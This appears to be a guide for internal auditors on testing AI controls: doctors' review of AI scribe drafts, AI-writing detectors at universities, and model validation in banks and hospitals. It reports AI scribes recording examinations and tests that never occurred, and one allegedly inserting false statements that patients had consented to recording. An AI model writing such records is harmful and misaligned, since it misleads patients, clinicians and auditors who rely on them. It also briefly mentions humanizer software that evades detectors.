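Doctors also need to remember the visit that a draft describes, so the hospital can hire actors to play patients. One British research collection includes recordings of 57 primary care consultations staged this way with real clinicians. In a test with 20 doctors, each sees five actors, the scribe drafts the notes, and a clinician on the audit team alters one draft in five before the doctor reads it. At about 75 minutes per doctor, this takes 25 hours of doctors' time. The audit team has to check every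 draft against the script first, because the scribe will also make errors.

Planting a good error is tricky. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete a fact completely from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact was still there in some form. Nearly a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. If an allergy deleted from the history still appears under "medications", a doctor who doesn't restore it hasn't missed much. The planted item must also be a real error. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports that a clinician agreed in only 14 of 24 cases that the records did not support the diagnoses researchers had inserted as errors. So a second clinician should confirm each planted error before the test begins.

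The auditors count an error in the AI draft as caught only if the signed note is correct. They should also count correct statements that doctors changed to wrong ones, because a nervous reviewer can introduce errors.

Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, and auditors should report results for the group, not for individuals. Doctors will realise that the patients are actors and will probably read more carefully than usual, so a bad result is strong evidence against the control, while a good one is weaker evidence for it.

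If the hospital keeps a random sample of recordings with patients' consent, a clinician can also compare the recording, the draft and the signed note for 60 real visits. This involves no deception, and any mistake found can be corrected in the patient's record.

Based on the best guide available, 60 visits would yield between 15 and 19 faulty drafts, about as many as in the planted test, and reviewing them would take 20 hours of a clinician's time at 20 minutes a visit. The estimate comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. One AI model proposed errors in the resulting notes. Two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, then tried to refute each error that the first model had rated of high or medium importance, and a third model settled their disagreements. At least one error survived in 31%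 of the 565 notes, or 25% without invented names and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided.

The reviewers need a written standard first. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer the same candidate errors, it upheld 9% of them under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. A hospital whose standard shifts between audits could easily mistake the effect for a change in its doctors.

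### Can a second AI do the checking?

A hospital that finds its doctors catching 60% of errors in AI drafts may want to add an automated checker that compares the note with the transcript and flags problems. Fox works at Composo, a firm that evaluates AI output, and his team had reason to hope that this would work, but their results are mixed. Ordinary checkers were good at spotting added or altered content but close to chance on omissions. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most cautious version flagged 25% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. On notes from real scribes, it flagged 52% of those with an omission and wrongly flagged 22% of clean ones.

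Somebody still has to judge the flags, and people may be too willing to accept them. In the census, two clinicians reviewed 33 errors that the AI reviewers had upheld, mixed with 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected. They judged 32 of the upheld errors and all 13 of the rejected ones to be genuine. Fox and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the AI standard was too strict or the clinicians agreed with whatever they were asked to check.

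### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

In late November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over its use of the scribe made by Abridge, which also supplies VA.

Everything in this paragraph is an allegation reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). A Sharp clinic recorded Saucedo's appointment in July 2025 without asking him, and he found out only by reading his notes. Abridge's software automatically added statements to medical charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had never happened. When Saucedo complained, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. More than 100,000 patients may have been recorded.

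Sharp's use of the scribe is undisputed, and Abridge (2025) had announced it in April. California law requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Sharp said that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. Saucedo is asking for damages, corrected medical records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. By early December 2026 there was no news of a ruling or a settlement, so no court is known to have decided whether the notes were false.

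Similar suits have followed, and their claims are also allegations. TechTarget reports one from April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also over Abridge and consent. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes another, against a hospital in Dayton, Ohio, over the vendor's use of recordings.

Auditors face a problem whoever wins the case. Suppose a hospital's policy is to ask every patient before recording, and its auditors check 60 AI-drafted notes for the consent statement. If software inserts that statement automatically, they will find it in all 60 whether or not anyone asked the patients, so the test would confirm only that the template works. If Saucedo's account is right, the clinician's review failed too, because whoever signed his note was in a position to know that nobody had asked him.

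The auditors' preference for independent evidence applies to software as well as to people. The announcement of the Sharp contract quotes one of Sharp's physician leaders: "If you didn't write it down, it didn't happen." Auditors follow much the same rule when they treat an undocumented control as one that did not operate. Many also assume that if somebody wrote it down, it probably happened. That assumption was never fully safe, but it was reasonable when a person had to type the sentence. It is weaker now that an AI scribe can write the sentence without anyone typing it.

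The census shows that AI-written notes can record actions that nobody took, and it contains many examples unconnected with Sharp. Two of the three products produced notes of physical examinations for telephone consultations. When a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, the note recorded that the patient had received that advice in the current visit. Another note recorded an ECG as performed in clinic that day, although the patient still had to arrange it with reception. The researchers did not study consent or name the products, so these examples do not support Saucedo's claim.

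Auditors can easily get better evidence of consent. They can telephone 60 patients within a week of their visits and ask whether anyone mentioned a recording. They can listen to the start of 60 recordings, although they won't hear requests made before the recording began. They can also count refusals. One Californian health system reports that more than 95% of its patients agree when asked, according to the California Hospital Association. This implies that a few refuse, so a clinic with 2,000 visits and no refusals on file is probably not asking.

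Internal auditors have to check the recordings while they exist, which may mean every month. Patients may not be able to check them. A Washington State judge ruled in 2026 that patients have no right to the audio of their visits, comparing it to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Auditors are much more likely to get access.

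Agreement between several records is weak evidence if they all come from one AI draft. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* found that unsupported diagnoses in AI-written notes, worded as possibilities, passed into later AI-written summaries, and that standard quality metrics did not detect them. The researchers added artificial notes to an old set of hospital records, so the rate in today's hospitals is unknown. Still, an auditor who checks a note against the discharge summary may be comparing an error with a copy of it. The ECG machine's log of tests and the pharmacy's dispensing record provide independent checks because the AI scribe did not write them.

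## AI-writing detectors in universities

A university that screens essays with an AI-writing detector uses an AI system as a control to catch students who submit a chatbot's work as their own, whereas doctors who review AI drafts are a human control on an AI system. If the detector misses an essay, the student gets marks for work they didn't do, and if it wrongly flags one, an honest student can face a misconduct panel. Auditors therefore need to know how often the detector is wrong and whether the staff who act on its flags correct its errors.

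### How detectors score text

Detectors look for stylistic patterns that distinguish AI writing from human writing. Pangram, a commercial detector, splits a text into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-written, and then produces an overall score and label (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). Its rival GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or mixed and assigns the most likely label (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*).

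Russell and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles and got different results on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram flagged an article that GPTZero classified as human-written.

A plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, so anyone can compare it with the essay. A detector has no source to show, so neither the student nor the panel can check its score this way. The score also estimates whether AI helped with the writing, not whether the student broke a rule. InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) points out that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

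### Vendors' claims and independent tests

GPTZero and Pangram both advertise false positive rates below 1%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). Some universities pass such claims on. *The Due Process Deficit* (Teleki, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI governance at 79 US universities, reports that Nova Southeastern University refers its lecturers to another tool, ZeroGPT, and repeats the company's claim of at least 99% accuracy.

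The simplest way to check a false positive rate is to run the detector on texts that people wrote before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Karr and colleagues did this with 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a larger test on 5,000 human-written abstracts, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a small one on 200 human texts from a public benchmark. All three studies also included AI-written or AI-rewritten text.

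| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0 of 306 | 3% of abstracts that AI wrote from the full paper |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 16% of the same abstracts |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 | 27% to 45% of abstracts that AI rewrote, depending on the field |
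| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The evidence supports both vendors' claims about writing done without AI. The test on 5,000 abstracts is the strongest evidence, because its result is consistent with a false-positive rate of at most 0.11%, whereas 0 of 306 is consistent with a rate of up to 1%. Abstracts by published scholars differ from student essays, but Isley and colleagues found much the same in essays by applicants to a US master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

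A university that uses Turnitin, however, can't assume these results apply to it. Teleki and colleagues cite a study in which Hadra and colleagues tested Turnitin and a tool called Originality on 192 texts, some of them by students of English as a foreign language. The tools classified only 61% and 69% of the texts correctly. Those figures count both missed AI writing and wrong flags as errors, so they don't give a false positive rate, but they are far below 99%.

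Older tools also flagged some groups of students far more often than others. In a 2023 study that Teleki and colleagues summarise, seven detectors flagged more than 47% of essays by non-native English speakers and fewer than 12% of those by native speakers. The tools relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary. Isley and colleagues found no such gap with GPTZero, so the newer products have probably improved. An auditor should still ask for separate figures for each group, as with the sepsis model.

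The detectors perform poorly when a text is partly human or when a student tries to hide the use of AI. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of human-written abstracts, much as a student might. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38%. They then ran the AI-written and AI-rewritten texts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to evade detection, and both detectors missed at least 96% of them. A student who lets AI polish an original argument is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the essay and then disguises it. The detectors' design is ineffective as a control against students determined to cheat.

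### What a flag is worth

Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, and the detector flags 80% of the AI essays. The number of wrong flags depends on the false positive rate for the other 9,000.

| | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 4% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 360 |
| All flags | 890 | 1,160 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 31% |

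The detector misses 200 AI-written essays in either case. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 4% increases the share of innocent students among those sent to a misconduct panel from one in ten to almost one in three.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students cheat. If AI wrote 200 of the 10,000 essays, the detector would flag 160 of them and, at a 1% false positive rate, 98 honest ones, so 38% of the flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 5,000, about 1% of the flags would be wrong. High rates of AI use are plausible in some settings. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the applicants whom Isley and colleagues studied, although the programme prohibited AI.

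Permitted AI editing changes the result far more. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 essays, students wrote 2,000 and polished them with AI as the rules allow, and students wrote 7,000 unaided. With a 1% false positive rate on unaided essays and GPTZero's 38% rate on polished ones, the detector would flag 800 of the AI-written essays, 760 of the polished ones and 70 of the unaided ones. Just over half of the 1,630 flagged essays would be by students who had broken no rule. The 38% may be too high for students who only correct their grammar, because Karr's team asked the AI to rewrite the prose. Still, a university that allows some AI help can't treat a vendor's false positive rate as the rate of wrong accusations.

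Panels should also be wary of treating several flags on one student as independent evidence. With a false-positive rate of 1% per essay, about a third of honest students would be flagged at least once over a degree with 40 essays if the errors were random. The errors are more likely to cluster on students whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, so three flags on one student could all be false for the same reason.

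### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) used the AI detector that Turnitin added to its plagiarism software in 2023. Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct at ACU in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to the ABC news report *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). ACU dropped the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. The documents indicate that ACU had known of problems with it for more than a year.

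A nursing student told Bergin that ACU had taken six months to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. A paramedic student, whose essay the detector had scored as 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. ACU's integrity officers had also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories.

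Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor at ACU, called the case figures "substantially overstated" and said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. She also said that it had immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved unauthorised or undisclosed use of AI. She accepted that some investigations had been too slow, expressed regret and said that officers no longer asked for search histories. ACU would not disclose how many students it had wrongly accused.

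These figures don't fit together. If ACU dismissed a quarter of 6,000 referrals and confirmed the rest, it confirmed 4,500 breaches. If half of those involved AI, the other 2,250 did not, but only about 600 referrals were for anything other than AI. Either the internal figures are wrong, as Broadley maintains, or many AI allegations led to findings of a different offence or were still unresolved. An auditor with the case list could determine which explanation is correct in a day.

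The accounts also conflict on the evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone, which is hard to reconcile with immediate dismissal of such cases. Both could be true if staff opened cases on the report alone and dismissed them once someone reviewed them, but "immediately" would then have to mean immediately after that review.

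The procedure at Australian Catholic University (ACU) also gave one person a lot of power. Under its *student academic integrity and misconduct policy*, an academic integrity officer receives allegations, determines the evidence and applies penalties. Auditors would object if one finance employee requested, approved and recorded the same payment. ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters* lists penalties ranging from compulsory training to the revocation of a degree.

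There is no public sign that ACU's internal auditors or any outside audit body examined the process. The known facts come from a journalist, leaked documents and the university's statement.

Similar doubts have arisen at the University of Melbourne, which also uses Turnitin's detector. One student told UMSU, the students' union, that someone at the misconduct hearing had conceded the technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation the following week. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* states that students can see neither the score nor the highlighted report. The university argues that critics often have poor free tools in mind and wrongly assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. Even if this is right, students who cannot see the report will struggle to point out errors in it.

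### Published rules at 79 universities

Teleki and colleagues examined what US universities publish about such procedures. In December 2025, three paid readers per university searched its public web pages for 11 items, spending at most five minutes on each. An item earned one point if it was present, half a point if it was partly there, and nothing if it was absent, unclear or contradictory. The researchers averaged the results into a score from 0 to 100. The University of New Hampshire scored highest, at 82, and two universities tied for the lowest score, 27.

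Two of the 11 items concern detectors: whether the university restricts, discourages or warns against them, and whether misconduct decisions require human review and cannot rest on a detector alone. Universities of every type and size scored lower on these items, and on ways for staff and students to influence policy, than on defining AI use and guiding lecturers. The researchers found that universities often don't specify how staff should interpret a detector's result, whether it is advice or proof, or what recourse an accused student has. Appeal was not one of the items, so the study doesn't show how many universities offer one.

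The scores are rough. The readers often disagreed about individual items, which the researchers take as a sign that the rules are hard to find or understand. Rules on internal websites did not count. On the item about discouraging detectors, a university that warns against all of them scores higher than one that has carefully tested its own.

The study assessed only whether a rule exists, so a university could get full marks for publishing the rule that Broadley described even if its staff ignored it. The researchers also had a language model do the scoring, and it ranked the University of Notre Dame 77th, while human readers had ranked it fifth. Auditors who use a chatbot to review their university's policies should check a sample of its answers.

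### What audit plans cover

The University of Virginia's auditors have included AI in two successive plans. The plan for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 covered AI tools in the academic division, to ensure that they posed no risk to security and privacy (The Cavalier Daily, *Audit, Compliance and Risk Committee approves FY 2026 and 2027 audit proposals*). The next plan, which runs through 2028, includes an audit of how the medical centre is responding to the growth of clinical AI (The Cavalier Daily, *Audit Committee approves University’s two-year, risk-based internal audit plan*, 2026). The chief audit executive, Carolyn Saint, highlighted this audit and named data misuse, privacy and transparency to patients as risks, but did not mention incorrect output. None of the academic audits she highlighted concerns AI.

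Other plans have a similar emphasis. The University of California Regents' *Compliance Plan for 2026-27 and Internal Audit Plan for 2026-27* (2026) lists 199 projects. Auditors will spend 300 hours on AI governance at Irvine and 500 hours on an AI scribe at UCLA. The UCLA audit will cover training, patients' consent, how long the hospital keeps transcripts, and the vendor, but its stated scope does not include the accuracy of the notes. In the University System of Georgia's *Rolling Audit Plan FY 26*, auditors planned to help review whether AI policies at the system's institutions comply with a board policy.

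AI is a prominent risk in the University of Minnesota's planning documents, and auditors advise on it, but none of the 12 audits planned for fiscal year 2027 is specifically about AI (University of Minnesota Board of Regents, *Audit & Compliance Committee Special Meeting*, 2026). The audit office expects to have 14 auditors for 176 auditable units, so many subjects have to wait.

None of these project descriptions mentions AI-writing detectors. The closest project is another UCLA audit, which will take 500 hours and check whether Student Affairs follows the Student Conduct Code, including its documentation requirements. If that audit covers academic misconduct, the auditors could easily add detector cases to their sample. Detectors may escape attention partly because vendors can add them to plagiarism software the university already has. Similarly, UTHealth Houston's auditors found that staff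 had renewed software without checking it for AI.

### Records that would let auditors test the control

Auditors can test whether the university's process catches the detector's errors, provided that the university keeps the right records. They should not decide whether a particular student cheated.

| Record | What auditors can test with it |
| --- | --- |
| The score, date and detector version for each flag | Whether anyone had tested the version in use |
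| The evidence on file at the allegation and at the decision | Whether the detector was the only evidence |
| The dates of the allegation, the decision and the release of results | How long cleared students waited |
| Every dismissal and successful appeal, with the reason | Which errors staff correct, and at what stage |
| The student's subject and language background | Whether wrong allegations fall mainly on some groups |

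The share of cases that end in dismissal or reversal is a poor estimate of the detector's error rate. A panel may dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of proof, and an innocent student may accept a small penalty to avoid months of uncertainty. The paramedic student told Bergin that students facing the cost of repeating a unit "just do what they want". A low number of appeals may mean the flags are accurate, or that students don't know they can appeal.

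A better test uses cases the university upheld. The auditors take 60 of them, remove the detector's report from each file and ask a second integrity officer, who has not seen the original decisions, whether the remaining evidence supports a finding. If it does in only 35, the other 25 probably depended on the detector, whatever the policy requires. Drafts, version histories and notes of a conversation about the essay are good evidence. A lecturer's impression that the essay reads like AI is much weaker evidence. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge essays, and GPTZero had classed as human or mixed about a third of those the officers thought were probably AI-written.

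A university can easily test the detector itself by running it on 3,000 of its own students' essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, if the contract and privacy law allow staff to upload them. If the detector flags six, its false positive rate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.4%. But if five of the six came from the 600 essays by international students, the rate for that group would be about 0.8%, some 20 times the rate for everyone else, and the auditors should report that difference despite the low overall rate.

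Staff can't use old essays to test how the detector treats permitted editing or how much AI writing it misses. They need to generate test essays with current chatbots, polish some student-written ones within the university's rules, and put a few through a humanizer. They should repeat these tests when students move to new models, because Pangram's miss rate varied strongly with the version of the model that had rewritten the text.

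## Independent model validation in banks, and its equivalent in hospitals

Auditors may have to arrange their own test to find out how often a hospital's sepsis model or a university's detector is wrong, because nobody else has run one. Large US banks, by contrast, have specialists test models they did not build, such as those that estimate which borrowers will stop paying or which payments look like money laundering. Internal auditors then check that the specialists do the job properly.

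### The guidance for banks, old and new

For fifteen years, the main text on model validation in banks was a supervisory letter known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017. Banks and their service providers relied on it heavily, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

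On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

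The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules. Applied to hospitals, it covers a sepsis score but not a prescribing system's dose limit.

### How a bank checks a model

Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which credit card customers will stop paying within a year. The bank lists the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to judge its risk. It then decides how much the model matters, based on exposure, such as the amount of lending the model influences, and on purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally carries more risk than one that doesn't. Models that matter more get stricter checks.

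Validation comes next, normally before anyone uses the model. The validators examine its design, assumptions and data, and they compare its predictions with what happened to real customers, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 customers will default, the bank should see about 200 defaults, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 230. If 310 customers default, the prediction was too low, perhaps because the economy worsened or because the model was trained on customers unlike the present ones. In either case, the bank has to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. The bank continues the comparison after launch because a model that was accurate at first can become inaccurate later.

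A bank with an urgent need may start using a model before validation is complete. The agencies then expect the bank to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to consider extra controls, such as restricting the model's use.

Good validation depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A skilled validator who reports to someone outside the lending business still lacks that standing if the head of lending can ignore them. The agencies don't require a separate department. In their view, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on the reporting structure.

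Banks buy many models, and vendors may withhold the code, the data or the method. The agencies expect a bank to validate these models too, using its own staff or an outside party, and to keep comparing the outputs with real outcomes. A hospital can do the same with a purchased sepsis model, as Michigan did.

The Federal Reserve describes the usual role of a bank's internal auditors as evaluating whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow the policies. Internal auditors generally do not build or validate models.

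### Generative AI is outside the guidance

The agencies left generative AI out of the new guidance, along with agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. In a footnote, they explain that both are new and changing quickly. A bank's general risk management should determine the controls on them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

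On 4 November 2026, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term comes from a recent executive order and refers to what US law had called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots. The framework (OCC, 2026) groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Internal audit comes under assurance, together with testing, documentation and vendors.

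According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), this guide for examiners creates no enforceable standards for banks. The firm says a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to a system that gives varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. The bank's monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A hospital could monitor its AI scribe the same way.

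The OCC suggests, as an example, that a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That is sensible for a bank, but it would mislead a hospital, where the internal draft may be a clinical note used in treating patients.

The exclusion also means that neither of the two main sets of guidance fully covers a hospital's AI systems. COSO's 2026 guidance is for generative AI, so it suits the scribe. The bank agencies' guidance covers everything except generative AI and is a better fit for the sepsis model. Auditors at a hospital with both systems would do well to use both sets of guidance.

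### Auditing the validators

The bank arrangement shows how the three lines model could work for AI. Developers and lending managers are the first line, validators are the second, and internal audit is the third. The validators measure how often the model is wrong, so the auditors only have to determine whether the validators' findings can be trusted.

For the credit card model and others like it, they could do the following.

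- Compare the inventory with the models that actually run on the bank's systems, to find any that nobody listed.
- Pick 25 models and check that each validation came before first use. For any that didn't, look for the limits that should have applied in the meantime.
- Read what the validators restricted, then find out whether the lending staff obeyed. A rule against using the model for small-business loans is easy to check against the loan files.
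- Rerun one validation from the original data.
- Count the models that validators rejected, restricted or sent back.

The last count needs careful interpretation. If validators passed all 200 models that they saw in five years, either the developers are excellent or nobody is challenging them. The auditors could find out which by repeating the planted-error test with validators in place of doctors. They would give the validators an old model with a fault that has since come to light, without telling them about the fault, and see whether the validators find it.

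Internal audit can rely on validators who do good work, and the IIA wants chief audit executives to consider doing so. However, it can rely on them only for what they tested. If validators tested a model on last year's customers, their results provide no evidence about a product launched this spring.

### How many hospitals test their models

US surveys give a rough idea of how many hospitals have anyone doing this work. According to Healthcare Dive, a study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* (January 2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

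The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) has newer numbers from the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records. The table covers those hospitals.

| What hospitals had evaluated on their own data | 2023 | 2024 |
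| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, for at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, for all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, for at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Performance after launch, for all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| Performance after launch, for at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |

Nong's 61% and the 82% can't be compared directly to measure improvement. Both teams used the 2023 survey but counted differently, and Nong's figures are close to the 63% and 44% for "all or most" models. On that measure, accuracy testing rose by 8 percentage points in a year and bias testing by 13. This is progress, but more than a quarter of hospitals still could not report that they had checked most of their models for accuracy.

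An auditor would want to know what "evaluated" meant. The survey went to hospital chief executives, who were asked to pass it to whoever knew most about health IT, typically the chief information officer. About half of the hospitals replied. Survey answers are inquiry, the weakest kind of audit evidence, and the person answering may have bought the models. A "yes" could mean a thorough validation or a few hours spent checking a model that predicts missed appointments, because the question covered scheduling and billing models as well as clinical ones. It also allowed data from the hospital "or health system", so a hospital could answer "yes" based on a test at a sister hospital. The sepsis studies showed that results from one hospital can be a poor guide to how a model performs at another.

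The "don't know" answers may be the most useful part of the survey. For accuracy, 15% of respondents answered "don't know", and for bias 21% did. Very few seem to have answered "none". So at roughly one hospital in seven, the person who knew most about its IT did not know whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy. A hospital auditor could report that as a finding immediately.

Evaluation rates also differed widely by type of hospital. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in larger systems had evaluated accuracy, apparently for all or most models, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. The accuracy figure for independent hospitals had been 44% a year earlier, so they did not share in the general improvement.

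Nong and colleagues found the same pattern in the earlier data, and more testing at hospitals with high operating margins, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that had built their own models also tested more than those that used their record vendor's. From a risk point of view it should be the reverse, since a hospital knows least about the models it didn't build. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested for hospitals skipping the work: cost, underestimating the harm, lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it.

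These figures don't cover scribes, because the questions were about predictive models. In the same 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals already used generative AI in their records and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

### Who the second line is in a hospital

In 2024, 74% of surveyed hospitals that used predictive AI said several parties were accountable for evaluating it. The most common were a special AI committee (66%) and department heads (60%). Chang and colleagues thought this resembled the three lines in banking.

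The resemblance to model validation in banks is slight. A department head who uses the model belongs to the first line, so counting them as a second evaluator adds no independence. Respondents could not choose internal audit or a risk office because neither was listed as an answer. When four parties are accountable, each may assume that another has done the test.

UC San Diego Health is closer to the banks, because its staff review every AI-based decision support tool before launch and monitor it afterwards. Its AI committee clearly has the expertise for "effective challenge". An auditor would still have to establish its independence and authority by asking whether the people who reviewed a tool had also helped to build or choose it, and whether the committee has ever stopped a tool that a senior doctor wanted. The minutes should record any such decision.

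Other hospitals could copy the banks' sequence. The committee lists every tool, including those that came free with the records system, and ranks them by how badly a wrong output could harm a patient, whereas banks rank by financial consequences. Someone who had no part in buying or building the tool validates it and writes down its limits, for example that nobody has tested it on children. The committee then approves, restricts or rejects the tool and sets a date for the next check.

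Ranking the tools keeps the workload manageable. The full check of a sepsis model outlined earlier takes about three weeks of an analyst's time and 80 hours of clinicians' time. For a hospital with 30 predictive tools, fully checking every one would occupy two analysts for a year. If only eight of the tools influence treatment, fully checking those would take about half of one analyst's year and 640 hours of clinicians' time, and the other 22 could get a lighter review.

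If a hospital has no second line that independently validates its AI tools, internal audit has no validation work to rely on. The auditors can still report to the board that nobody independent has tested the tools, which would be more useful than reporting how often the oversight committee met.

### What outside rules require

A hospital might build a second line because somebody makes it. As of December 2026, hardly anybody does.

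The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance in 2025. It calls for policies and a governance structure that includes leaders, IT staff, compliance staff, clinicians, and people responsible for safety and privacy. Internal audit is not on that list either. The guidance also calls for reports to the governing board on AI activity and adverse events, as summarised in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). The Joint Commission (2025) warns that even software the Food and Drug Administration has approved can cause errors when a hospital fits it into existing work, which is a good reason to test it locally.

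The guidance is voluntary, and in spring 2026 it was not part of the accreditation that hospitals need to bill insurers. According to the same article, it could still affect liability in court and may be "aspirational" for many hospitals.

The Joint Commission added a certification in June 2026, which is also voluntary. It covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and staff training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reported that it does not certify individual tools. William Walders, the commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that organisations anywhere "on the spectrum of maturity" could adopt it. That makes it a reasonable starting point. A board should treat the certificate like a vendor's ISO certificate, as evidence of a process and not of an error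 rate.

US law is stricter about discrimination. In 2024 HHS, the US health department, issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers flowcharts and formulas as well as AI, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The rule applies to any provider that takes Medicare payments, and the compliance date for these tools was 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

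This duty still appears to be in force, but its enforcement is doubtful. A federal court struck down other parts of the rule in October 2025, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. Those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that HHS was reorganising, that its priorities were changing and that it had taken down several compliance resources.

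The rule would not require hospitals to measure accuracy even if HHS fully enforced it. A model that missed two thirds of sepsis cases in every group could comply with both the rule and the Texas law on AI. The rule is still the strongest criterion available to auditors in the US, because it is binding and implies that hospitals keep an inventory. Auditors can ask for the list of tools that use these inputs and for what the hospital did about each one. Sensitivity and false alarms by age, sex and race would be the natural evidence that the hospital made a reasonable effort.

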